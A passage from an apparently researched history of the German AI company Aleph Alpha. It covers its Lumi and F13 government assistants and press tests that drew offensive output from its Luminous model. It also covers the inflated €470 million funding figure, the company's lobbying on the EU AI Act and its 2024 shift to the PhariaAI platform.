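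The press release went further and promised the "successful prevention of hallucinations", but it gave no error rates. Withholding answers that have no matching source should remove many made-up claims, but a model can still misread a real paragraph. The user then sees a wrong answer next to a genuine source, though she can read the source and notice the error.

### Lumi, the citizen assistant in Heidelberg

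Heidelberg, Aleph Alpha's home city, was one of the company's first public-sector customers. It began testing Lumi, a chatbot based on Luminous, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Older chatbots on city websites mostly matched questions to prepared answers, but Lumi could respond to questions nobody had programmed in advance, according to All About Industries' *AI language models European competition for Open AI*.

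City staff tested Lumi first, and then Heidelberg opened it to all residents. The local news site Rheinneckarblog reported that they could ask how to register a new address within the city or when the paper bin would be emptied. Lumi answered from the city's public information. This was a sensible first use for a young technology, because the documents were not confidential and a wrong answer about bin collection would do little harm. The city called the project a "brave step into the future" and wanted to use the conversations to learn what residents ask about and how they phrase it.

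*Aleph Alpha vs ChatGPT*, a blog post by the software company UI.Vision, described Lumi's answers as "somewhat underwhelming" after a brief trial. It said Lumi was better than the average help bot and would have been impressive before ChatGPT. This was one person's informal test, but residents who had used ChatGPT at home probably made the same comparison. Lumi lasted longer than many such pilots. The City of Heidelberg's web page *Elections and Civic Participation* still carried its greeting in 2026. Aleph Alpha had long since retired Luminous by then, so if Lumi still works, it probably runs on another model.

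### F13, the text assistant of Baden-Württemberg

F13 was a bigger project, intended for the staff of a whole state. Aleph Alpha and the innovation lab of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Heidelberg, presented it on 30 May 2023. Nemitz (2023), in *Integration of artificial intelligence in the administration of Baden-Württemberg*, describes it as a text assistant meant to reduce state employees' workload. Officials could use it to search documents or draft text, and they remained responsible for the result. Unlike Lumi, it was not for use by the public.

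A new version went into regular use 14 months later, on 25 July 2024. Aleph Alpha (2024) names the state's IT agency BITBW, the public-sector consultancy PD and Schwarz Group's cloud service STACKIT as partners. GovTech Campus Germany helped provide the platform. EMEA Tribune's *Baden-Württemberg to be first German state using AI in administration* reported that other German administrations would be able to use F13 from September.

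When Aleph Alpha announced nationwide availability later that year, the list of functions had grown to research, fact checking, translation, text generation, summaries and transcription. Some of these were still to come, according to heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI*.

STACKIT, which offered an administrative assistant from Aleph Alpha with functions similar to F13's, estimated in *The AI assistant for public administration* that 40–60% of the work in public administration is repetitive knowledge work. That is a supplier's estimate of how much work an assistant could help with, and the actual time saved may be a lot smaller, since someone still has to check the drafts. Björn Beck of the state's innovation lab thought that staff accept new software when they notice a benefit. In *Björn Beck*, an interview with the IT company Bechtle, he gave the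 example of family court judges, who he said would never want to calculate maintenance payments on paper now that they have a tool for it.

STACKIT then took its assistant off the market for the time being. In *GovTech AI Assistant for public administration*, it promises a more powerful replacement. F13 became open-source software, and the state of Saarland started a pilot with it, as Peter reports in *F13 in Saarland*. Because the code is open, a state can hire another company to maintain the assistant, which makes the state more independent but F13 a less secure source of income for Aleph Alpha.

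### What testers found in Luminous itself

Lumi and F13 used Luminous for limited tasks. Anyone could test prompts on the model directly in the Playground, an Aleph Alpha web page, and German journalists did so in late 2023. Luminous produced text that disparaged Muslims and women and argued in favour of Hitler and National Socialism, according to Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site that summarised reports in *Zeit*, *Tagesspiegel* and *Golem*.

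*Heidelberg AI sees gays as “perpetrators”* (2023) reports two prompts that *Golem* gave Luminous. One asked why Hitler had had positive effects, and Luminous wrote that he "brought the Germans together". The other began "Gay men should", and Luminous added that they should see themselves as perpetrators and no longer as victims.

The first prompt already contained the claim, and a model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a text in the direction it started. The second prompt did not, so a leading question can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to refuse or contradict such requests. Aleph Alpha had promised in 2021 that whoever built an application on its models would control the values those models expressed. This left the work largely to its customers, which is defensible for a supplier of components but fits poorly with a sales pitch about European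 values.

Aleph Alpha replied that it made services for companies and organisations, not for end users. Mimikama found that the company had also adjusted its filters and that its website now used the term "sovereign AI" instead of "European values". The reply had some merit, since officials using F13 would rarely type such prompts, but customers would have to do more work before offering Luminous to the public. VIER's *Luminous Supreme Control*, a comparison page from a German maker of customer-service software, notes that even this improved version of the model needs fine-tuning for chat to prevent discriminatory answers.

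The "control" versions were better at following instructions. LLM Benchmarks' *Aleph Alpha Luminous Extended* records a simple outside test of Luminous-extended, the 30-billion-parameter model. When prompted for a product description of a wireless charger, the model kept repeating the sentence "The charger is for a smartphone." The control version wrote a usable description.

It did worse on a small programming task in the same test. LLM Benchmarks' *Aleph Alpha Luminous Extended Control* shows the model's function for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The function returns 0 whatever the user enters, although the code looks right at first glance. It sets both starting numbers to 0 when the second should be 1, so every later number is a sum of zeros. An importance map would presumably have highlighted the word "Fibonacci" in the request without revealing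 the mistake.

### The Transparency Index

Aleph Alpha did much better in a ranking of how much developers disclose. In May 2024, Luminous scored 75 out of 100 in the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which put the company among the top three of 14 developers. The average score was 58 and the highest was 85, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

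The index consists of 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its data sources, the computing power it used, its test results or its rules for users. A developer gets a point for each one it satisfies. For the first edition, in October 2023, the Stanford team searched for this information itself. For the second, it asked 19 companies to submit reports and scored the 14 that agreed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that roughly half of Aleph Alpha's points came from information it had not published before. The high score therefore partly reflects the company's willingness to submit a report.

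The index measures how much the public can learn about a model's development, while AtMan helps explain a single answer. Neither shows whether the answers are correct or harmless. Stanford CRFM found that information about copyright in the training data and about how well safeguards work remained scarce across all 14 developers.

The linguist Mark Dingemanse, who works on a rival index of open AI models, was unimpressed by the result. Dingemanse (2025) had looked for Luminous and found documentation but no model to examine. After Aleph Alpha marked that documentation as outdated, he wondered whether Luminous had ever been a working language model, and suggested that it might have been another supplier's model under a new name. This suspicion is hard to maintain, because journalists and outside testers had used Luminous and the company had published research based on it. His point about access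 was better, because Aleph Alpha never released the parameters of Luminous, which left outsiders with little means of checking the company's disclosures about the model.

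## November 2023, the half-billion-dollar funding round

By May 2023 Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million. In his written statement to the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis put this at about a thousandth of OpenAI's funding. Less than six months later the company announced a funding round of more than half a billion dollars, just under a quarter of which was money for shares.

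### The announcement in Berlin

Aleph Alpha presented its Series B round on 6 November 2023 at the Berlin office of the state of Baden-Württemberg. In its press release, Aleph Alpha (2023) said it had "raised more than 500 million US Dollars" from seven new investors and several existing ones.

Ipai, Bosch Ventures and companies of Schwarz Group led the round. Ipai, short for Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence, is a project of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation in Heilbronn. Dieter Schwarz is also the billionaire behind Schwarz Group, so two of the three lead investors are linked to him. The other new investors were the software company SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the investment arm of the media group Burda and the Berlin consultancy Christ&Company.

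Several of these investors also had a use for Aleph Alpha's product, and in this round they bought from the company as well as investing in it. Rolf Schumann, co-head of Schwarz Digits, wanted the technology for Schwarz Group's own companies and for outside customers of its cloud and security services. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which invested through its venture arm Pathfinder, had already built a cloud service on Luminous.

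Robert Habeck, Germany's vice chancellor and economy minister, attended the announcement, as did Florian Stegmann, head of Baden-Württemberg's state chancellery, according to Silicon Canals. Habeck called the company an incredible success story and said that Europe had to speed up or be left behind. He also complained that the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, held a few days earlier, had spent too little time on AI's opportunities. Andrulis asked politicians not to overdo the coming regulation. *Half a billion for AI start-up Aleph Alpha*, a dpa news agency report published by Aussiedlerbote, included these remarks and said that a significant part of the money was a commitment from Ipai.

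Much of the press was as enthusiastic as Habeck. Table.Media's *$500 million for German AI start-up Aleph Alpha* (2023) ranked the round as the second-largest in European AI to date. The business newspaper *Handelsblatt* put Andrulis on its cover and wrote that all of Europe should hope for his success. Ludwig Ensthaler of 468 Capital, Aleph Alpha's first investor, told Bergen that his reaction to the cover was "Is this a joke?" The company had around 60 employees at the time.

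### What the €470 million consisted of

Aleph Alpha did not publish the amounts behind the total until July 2024, when it gave them to the startup news site Gründerszene. The total was €470 million, slightly over $500 million at the exchange rate on the day of signing. The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) relays the breakdown:

| Part | Amount | Share of total | Who could spend it | When it arrives |
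|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | €110 million | 23% | Aleph Alpha | By the end of 2023 |
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% | Aleph Alpha Research | Over ten years |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% | Aleph Alpha, after covering the cost of delivery | Not published |

Aleph Alpha's management could freely spend only the €110 million of equity, under the supervision of a board. The company's later accounts fit this figure. The *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its group balance sheet, lists a capital reserve of €138.5 million at the end of 2024. The capital reserve is what shareholders have paid in beyond the nominal value of their shares. Subtracting the €28.3 million from the two earlier rounds leaves about €110 million. The 2023 figure could be slightly lower, because the reserve may already include some of an investment of undisclosed size that Deutsche Bank (2024) announced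 in November 2024.

The equity, about $118 million, could have paid for one training run on the scale of GPT-4, which costs about $117 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. That would have left almost nothing for salaries or for repeating a failed run.

The research funding was almost three times as large, but the company had much less control over it. Bergen describes it as a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. All of it was for Aleph Alpha Research, a separate organisation led by co-founder Samuel Weinbach and Yasser Jadidi, its chief research officer. Aleph Alpha called this organisation its research subsidiary, but The Decoder reports that it belonged to the non-profit Ipai Foundation. Investors who bought shares in Aleph Alpha therefore acquired no part of the €300 million. The company benefited through a licence agreement that gave it the exclusive right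 to commercialise the research results.

Aleph Alpha said the research money came without conditions, except that it was reserved for the research organisation. *Handelsblatt* had reported in the summer of 2023 that Aleph Alpha would benefit only indirectly, and that other companies could also use the joint findings because the partners planned to publish them. This need not contradict the exclusive licence, since a laboratory can publish a paper on a new training method and still license the finished model to a single company.

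The ten-year period makes the sum less impressive. In equal instalments, which is an assumption because the payment schedule is not public, the grant comes to €30 million a year. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 8% a year the whole grant has a present value of:

30 × (1 − 1.08^−10) / 0.08 ≈ €201 million

So discounting removes a third of the headline value, even at a rate that is modest for such a risky industry. The calculation probably understates the effect of the delay, because rivals were increasing their spending on training very quickly. The instalment for 2033 could not help Aleph Alpha compete in 2024. At the price used above, one GPT-4-sized training run would have used up nearly four years of the grant. Still, €30 million a year is a lot for a research group of a few dozen people, and few startups can promise their scientists ten years of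 funding.

The remaining €60 million consisted of promises by investors to buy from Aleph Alpha. The company called some of them "preconsumption licenses" because customers committed to licences before they needed them. Bergen calls them revenue guarantees. This kind of funding gives the customer the most say, since a bank or manufacturer that commits to software expects to influence what it does. The orders gave Aleph Alpha a reason to build products for its shareholders' businesses. That may have been useful discipline, but it did not pay for a larger general model.

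These orders also make the company's later sales harder to interpret. A contract with an outside customer shows that the customer chose the product over its rivals, but an investor that places an order as part of a funding round may be supporting its own investment.

### How the breakdown became public

Each of the three parts was at least partly public. Aleph Alpha's press release mentioned the research by Ipai, the commitments to joint business development and the licences, but gave no amounts for them. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that only a quarter of the money was equity. The half-billion headline figure spread anyway. At the start of 2024, Andrulis defended it in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, saying that Aleph Alpha would receive the full amount and had not inflated it with computing power or anything similar.

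The journalist Thomas Knüwer challenged the figure in June 2024. A source with access to the term sheet, the document that sets out an investment's main conditions, told him that investors had paid about $100 million for about 20% of the shares. Knüwer argued that licence purchases are revenue and do not belong in a funding round. He also noticed that the German press release used the vague term financial "contributions", and he criticised the many outlets that had repeated the sum without checking it. The Decoder admitted to being one of them. Aleph Alpha declined to comment.

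The business magazine *Capital* then obtained internal documents, including the unpublished annual report for 2023. Its investigation, available in English as Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*, found that the company had received less than €110 million in the round. Aleph Alpha had about €108 million in its bank account at the end of 2023, apparently up from about €6 million a year earlier, and *Capital* could not find the rest on the balance sheet. A presentation for investors showed that the company had originally sought only $100 million.

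A spokesperson did not address the discrepancy directly and referred *Capital* to articles in *Handelsblatt* and the *Financial Times* that had already described the make-up of the round. The breakdown Aleph Alpha gave Gründerszene was a much better answer, but it came more than eight months after the announcement.

Knüwer's main objection is sound. "Raised" normally means that a company has received or will receive money for shares or as a loan, but Aleph Alpha had sold shares for less than a quarter of the sum it said it had raised. Much of the rest was already public: Aleph Alpha had announced its research partnership with Ipai in June 2023, and *Handelsblatt* had reported the €300 million that summer. In November, Aleph Alpha counted the same commitment as part of a funding round.

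*Capital* showed that the half billion had not arrived as cash, but its absence from the balance sheet does not prove that nobody had promised it. The grant was for a separate organisation and would be paid over ten years, so it would not have been in Aleph Alpha's bank account in December 2023. Orders appear in the accounts only when a customer pays or the company delivers.

Aleph Alpha may have misled people on purpose. The Decoder's explanation, that the company wanted a number that looked respectable beside those of its international rivals, is probably right. The press release contained enough to make a careful reader suspicious, and the *Financial Times* did the sum within days or weeks. Andrulis later made things worse with a defence that was accurate only in the narrow sense that no computing power was included. A newspaper reader would have understood him to mean that the company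 would receive half a billion.

The technology analyst Philipp Klöckner told *Capital* that the announcement was a publicity stunt meant to show that Germany could finance huge AI projects, and that it had shown the opposite. His second point is harder to support. Aleph Alpha asked for $100 million in equity and got about $118 million, so its claim that the round was oversubscribed seems correct. The round doesn't show what German investors would have done if the company had asked for $400 million.

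### What the company was worth

Aleph Alpha has not confirmed any valuation from the round. Andre Retterath, who chaired its board, told Bergen that the unusual structure made one difficult to calculate, and called the deal "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI. The difficulty is real if the price of the shares depended on the grant and the orders. An investor may pay more for a share in a company that has a guaranteed research budget. Still, the shares themselves had a price, and Knüwer's source gives a way to estimate it:

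post-money valuation = money paid for new shares / fraction of the company they represent

Paying $100 million for a 20% stake implies a valuation of $500 million. The top of Knüwer's range, $625 million, would correspond to $125 million for the same stake. With the confirmed €110 million for 20%, the valuation is €550 million after the investment and €440 million before it.

The group balance sheet for 2025 offers a rough check. During that year Aleph Alpha's subscribed capital, the total nominal value of its shares, rose by €405 to €57,977. Its capital reserve rose by €4.252 million. If the new shareholders paid both amounts, each euro of nominal capital cost them about €10,500, and the whole company was worth:

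57,977 × €10,500 ≈ €609 million

At that price, €110 million would have bought about 18% of the company, an independent estimate close to the 20% that Knüwer reported. This does not prove what investors paid in 2023, because the parties may have agreed the 2025 price earlier or attached special rights to the shares.

A much higher valuation of about €2.7 billion also circulates, but it is very hard to reconcile with these numbers and is not a reliable figure for 2023. At that valuation, €110 million would have bought only 4% of the company. The figure may come from treating the whole half billion as payment for shares, since $500 million divided by 20% is $2.5 billion, which is roughly the same size.

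### The 2023 accounts

*Capital* reported that Aleph Alpha had just under €1 million in revenue in 2023 and lost about €18.9 million. The company's sales target was $6 million (about €5.5 million) according to *Capital*, or €5.9 million according to the documents Bergen saw. Its revenue was less than a fifth of either figure.

The €60 million in orders was more than sixty times what Aleph Alpha had sold in the whole year and about three times its 2024 revenue target of around €20 million. This helps explain why the orders mattered so much to a company trying to present itself as a growing business, since its investors could supply much of the growth that its other customers had not.

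Aleph Alpha lost almost twice as much in 2023 as in all its earlier years together, judging by the accumulated loss of €29.6 million that it carried into 2024. But it had €108 million in the bank, enough to cover losses at the same rate for more than five years. Its total costs for the year, including staff and hardware, were about €20 million, so it can't have been paying for a training run anywhere near the scale of GPT-4's.

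The poor sales were more worrying, because 2023 should have been an easy year to sell a language model. ChatGPT had made large companies curious, and Aleph Alpha had the support of ministers and had appeared on a newspaper cover. *Capital* cited media reports that many users were unhappy with the quality of Luminous. Sales may also have been poor partly because public authorities and industrial groups buy slowly, so interest in spring 2023 would not produce much revenue by December.

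People who worked at the company or were close to it told Bergen that the months around the funding round were turbulent. The leadership argued about whether to launch a chatbot and whether to expand outside Germany. Some of Bergen's sources said that investors considered looking for a new chief executive before deciding to hire a chief operating officer instead. Retterath denied that the directors had considered replacing Andrulis.

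### What rivals raised in the same year

Aleph Alpha's half billion made it look like a competitor of the best-funded AI companies outside the United States. Its equity gives a more useful comparison:

| Company | Funding in 2023 | Compared with Aleph Alpha's equity |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | €110 million (about $118 million) | 1 |
| Cohere | $270 million | 2.3 times |
| Mistral | €490 million in two rounds | 4.5 times |
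| Anthropic | About $2.2 billion paid in its main deals, with up to $4.25 billion more promised | 19 times, counting only the money paid |
| OpenAI | A reported $10 billion from Microsoft, over several years | 85 times |

The figures for the American companies also call for caution. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Anthropic receive cloud computing from the technology giants that invest in them, which increases the giants' cloud sales. Some of the money effectively goes in a circle, much as it does when Aleph Alpha's shareholders order its software. The difference is that a developer can use computing time directly to train a larger model.

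In May, Andrulis had told a Bundestag committee that OpenAI already had 20 billion at its disposal, about 700 times what Aleph Alpha had raised. The new equity brought Aleph Alpha's total to about €138 million and reduced the ratio to about 145, but Andrulis had also warned the committee that OpenAI might soon receive a great deal more.

The comparison with Mistral was more uncomfortable, because Silicon Valley's head start could not explain the gap. Mistral, a Paris company founded only that spring, closed a €385 million round in December, a month after the announcement in Berlin. That was three and a half times the equity in Aleph Alpha's round.

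Aleph Alpha could probably have raised more. According to Bergen's sources, it turned down a financing offer from the American chipmaker Intel and focused on German investors. Andrulis would not discuss the offer, but said he preferred a deal that did not require him to buy computing resources from an investor, and backers who imposed no "strategic limitations". The choice was consistent with selling independence from American suppliers, but Aleph Alpha still depended on its investors. Nearly two thirds of the package came from one foundation in Heilbronn, and Schwarz Group later became far more important to the company.

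## Aleph Alpha and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2025

Talks on the EU's AI Act broke down on 10 November 2023, four days after Robert Habeck celebrated Aleph Alpha's funding round in Berlin. France and Germany wanted to withdraw the planned rules for foundation models, and the European Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that the two governments argued the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, left the room thinking the proposal had at best a 10% chance.

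### Rules for models or for their uses

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. Software that sorts job applications would face strict rules, and a spam filter almost none. Foundation models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can do both jobs. Meyer (2023) writes in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that rules for applications would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

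After ChatGPT's success, the Parliament wanted to close this gap. In June 2023 it adopted a draft whose Article 28b put duties on the makers of all foundation models, however customers used the models. Makers would have to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

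Germany, France and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper in November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI and not in the technology. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Every maker would have to publish a model card describing the model's abilities and limits, with details such as the number of parameters and the results of bias and security tests. Codes of conduct would cover the rest. A public body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Sanctions could follow later if makers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach" with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

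### Who would pay

Jonas Andrulis had argued against Article 28b in May, in a written statement to the Bundestag's digital committee. He asked how a small company could prove that it had reduced risks to democracy or the environment. He said it would need experts in constitutional law, health and environmental protection, at a cost nobody could predict. He also wrote that customers were already raising the expected rules in contract negotiations. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser and lobbyist for Mistral, went further and said that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

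The argument rests on fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025) cites an estimate that compliance could cost an AI startup €200,000 a year. That equals about 1% of Aleph Alpha's total costs in 2023, but more than a fifth of its revenue. The same amount would be negligible for Google. The estimate is probably not too low, since it comes from a venture capital firm and the German AI Association, of which Aleph Alpha is a member. However, it covers AI startups in general, so it may not fit a company that trains its own models.

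Andrulis added that rich foreign corporations were calling for strict regulation because they could afford armies of lawyers. This part of his case is weak. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on documents obtained through freedom of information requests, which show large American companies trying to soften the rules. Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts, and Google asked negotiators to reject the stricter tier for advanced models. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the companies' own position papers support its account here.

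The campaign group also gave the clearest version of the opposing argument. If the law covers only applications, the companies and authorities that use a model have to meet all the requirements, while its maker has none. A housing office that used Luminous to help decide on subsidies, for example, would have to make sure that the system didn't discriminate, but it couldn't inspect the training data or retrain the model. If 50 such offices each paid €50,000 to test the same model for prejudice, they would spend €2.5 million on work that the maker could have done once. Even if the maker tested the model, the offices would need some tests of their own, because the risks also depend on how an office uses the answers, but they would need far fewer. The offensive texts that journalists drew from Luminous that same autumn were a problem with the model itself.

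Andrulis had conceded part of this in May. He wrote that companies using generative AI for high-risk purposes could act responsibly only if they knew the supplier's methods and could control the system the model ran on. Aleph Alpha sold both. He objected to a requirement to prove the absence of broad social harms, and to settling copyright, data protection and climate policy in the same law.

The joint paper met with strong criticism. Agnès Callamard of Amnesty International called innovation versus regulation a "false dichotomy", ANSA (2023) reported. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for constitutional law, criticised the plan as lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions. The paper did lack sanctions, at least for the first years, but it allowed a public body to check the model cards. The most awkward critic for the German government was Axel Voss, the conservative member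 of the Parliament for whom Zenner worked. Voss had opposed an earlier plan to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but he pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was asking for.

### How much influence the startups had

Aleph Alpha had unusual access to the German government for a company of about 60 people. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts 12 meetings between June and November 2023 with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. In August Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. The German campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha asked politicians to regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves.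 Wissing defended the joint position in almost the same words, telling Reuters that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology", according to DailyAI.

Aleph Alpha spent little on lobbying. Its first entry in the German register of lobbyists, Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), dates from 17 August 2023 and names the AI Act as a subject. It lists 51 to 60 employees working on lobbying, which must be a mistake, because that was roughly the whole staff. A later version, Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), gives about a third of one full-time post for 2023 and spending of €30,001 to €40,000. The technology industry was spending €113 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Any influence Aleph Alpha had came from its standing as Germany's best hope in AI. The ministries also had their own reasons to associate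 with it. In April 2023 an internal memo at Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because of the heavy media coverage.

Mistral's political access in France came mainly through O. The French transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government, and French senators criticized his role at Mistral. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French startup, Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state act on it the next, but he did not say that this concerned the AI Act.

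Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two startups "tipped the scales", inferring this from the meetings and from the similarity between what the companies wanted and what the governments did. Meyer was also guessing at motives, though reasonably, when he linked the German position to the government's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha.

The German government already opposed classing foundation models as high-risk systems a few days before the Meseberg retreat. In a long answer on its AI policy, sent to the Bundestag on 25 August 2023, it objected to the classification because the models have no specific purpose (Bundesregierung, 2023). It was still reviewing what other rules should apply to them. OpenAI had proposed to the EU that it regulate uses instead of technology shortly before releasing ChatGPT, and Microsoft had repeated the proposal in March 2023, so that idea wasn't Aleph Alpha's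 own either.

Germany went from undecided to firmly opposed between August and November, the same months in which Andrulis was meeting its ministers. The existence of Aleph Alpha and Mistral almost certainly mattered, because France and Germany cited the interests of home-grown companies in their arguments. It is much harder to tell whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, since a government that wanted a national AI champion might have taken the same position without them.

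### The final law and the 10^25 FLOP line

The Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of negotiations. It was a compromise between the two positions:

| | Parliament's draft | Joint paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | All foundation models | All foundation models, in a single tier | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
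| Documentation | Technical documents and instructions for use | Model card | Technical documents for authorities, information for customers |
| Managing broad risks | Duty for all makers | Left to codes of conduct | Duty only for models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | No specific duty | Summary of all training content and a copyright policy |
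| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose models." Article 53 requires their makers to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Makers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

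Under Article 51, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its maker must then notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. Article 55 imposes heavier duties on the maker, who must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

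Aleph Alpha was nowhere near the line. Luminous-supreme took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold. Even the planned Luminous-World would have reached only about a ninth of it with the same training text. Pharia-1, which followed in 2024, had 7 billion parameters, so the number of tokens it would have needed to cross the line is:

10^25 / (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14

That is 240 trillion tokens, about 400 times as much text as Luminous-supreme was trained on. GPT-4, by contrast, was probably at about twice the threshold. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory called GPT-4 the only model above the threshold, although Google's Gemini Ultra was probably above it too.

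At the illustrative prices from the introduction, a training run that reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $56 million, nearly half of what Aleph Alpha had just raised by selling shares. The extra duties would therefore have applied to Aleph Alpha only if it had become the frontier laboratory it once wanted to be, and by then they would have been a modest expense. Even at ten times the €200,000 estimate, a year of compliance would cost about 4% as much as the training run.

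This makes the joint paper's opposition to two tiers look odd, at least as a way of protecting Aleph Alpha. A second tier put the heaviest duties on its largest rivals and spared Aleph Alpha. Mistral had more reason to worry, since it was raising much more money and could hope to reach the threshold for that tier. The fear of Article 28b was more justified, because the Parliament's draft had no such threshold for the duty to manage risks. The final Act removed that duty for companies of Aleph Alpha's size but kept binding rules on documentation and training data.

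Both startups found the result acceptable. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called it "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said that the current version was "fine". In its official reaction, Aleph Alpha (2023) welcomed the deal only "moderately" and warned that the many undefined legal terms could hurt smaller providers. In January 2024, Andrulis said that the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024).

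By March 2025 Andrulis was more worried about further changes to the Act. Germany's incoming coalition was discussing how to loosen it, and several founders were delighted. Andrulis told Sifted that he was always in favour of less friction and complexity, but that reopening the law might take a while and create new uncertainty. Aleph Alpha needed customers to sign contracts, and a bank or ministry had good reason to wait if the rules might change the following year.

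### Signing the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model makers in general terms. To explain how companies could meet them, the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, from model developers to civil society groups, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for models with systemic risk.

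On 29 July, four days before the duties took effect, Aleph Alpha announced that it would sign the code, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Models already on the market had another two years to comply. In Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance*, the company praised the code's emphasis on transparency towards customers and authorities, its lighter demands on small providers and its preference for dialogue in enforcement. It also expected more legal certainty, which Andrulis had been asking for since 2023. The company said it had helped to shape the code at the invitation of the EU's AI Office, but so many others took part that its influence is impossible to determine.

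Aleph Alpha wrote in the blog post that "progress does not come from resisting rules", even though it had spent the second half of 2023 resisting some rules with considerable success. Signing was still sensible, because the code creates no new legal obligations and Aleph Alpha had already disclosed much of what the transparency chapter covers, which earned it its high score in Stanford's transparency index.

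Aleph Alpha had early on used the coming Act as a selling point for its traceable answers. It could therefore oppose duties for model makers and still profit from duties for their customers, who would need a supplier that helped them comply. This position suited its business, whether or not anyone planned it.

In 2026 the company signed a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which involves watermarks and machine-readable information about the origin of a text or picture. Körner wrote in *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI*, on the company's blog, that doing the right thing was "a feature" and not a "legal tax", and he called trust European AI's strongest selling point. Signing the earlier code, in 2025, did little to set Aleph Alpha apart. The European Commission's list of signatories to that code also includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and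 Cohere, so a ministry that wanted a supplier committed to it could choose an American company.

Aleph Alpha kept lobbying for lighter rules while advertising its compliance. Its July 2026 entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), reports spending of €50,001 to €60,000 for 2025. The company's stated aims included applying the AI Act practically and with little bureaucracy, and interpreting copyright law in a way that leaves room for new technologies.

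## 2024, from building large models to selling the PhariaAI platform

In late August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, a software platform on which companies and public authorities can run large language models (LLMs) from different developers. The company kept developing its own models, but they were no longer its main product, and it stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Jonas Andrulis told Bergen, adding that the investment wasn't justified.

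### What had changed by 2024

Andrulis pointed to the few rich companies that now dominated the field and to their expensive contest for computing power. According to heise online's *PhariaAI*, he had already said a few months earlier that developing a new large language model was not worthwhile. *Big Tech's dive into AI is to guard market heft* (Hersey, 2024) reports that he argued in October that nobody had a working business model for building such models, but the technology giants built them anyway to strengthen their existing monopolies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Aleph Alpha Bets on Curated Models to Rival OpenAI* quotes him as saying, "OpenAI has tons of revenues but there's just no profit."

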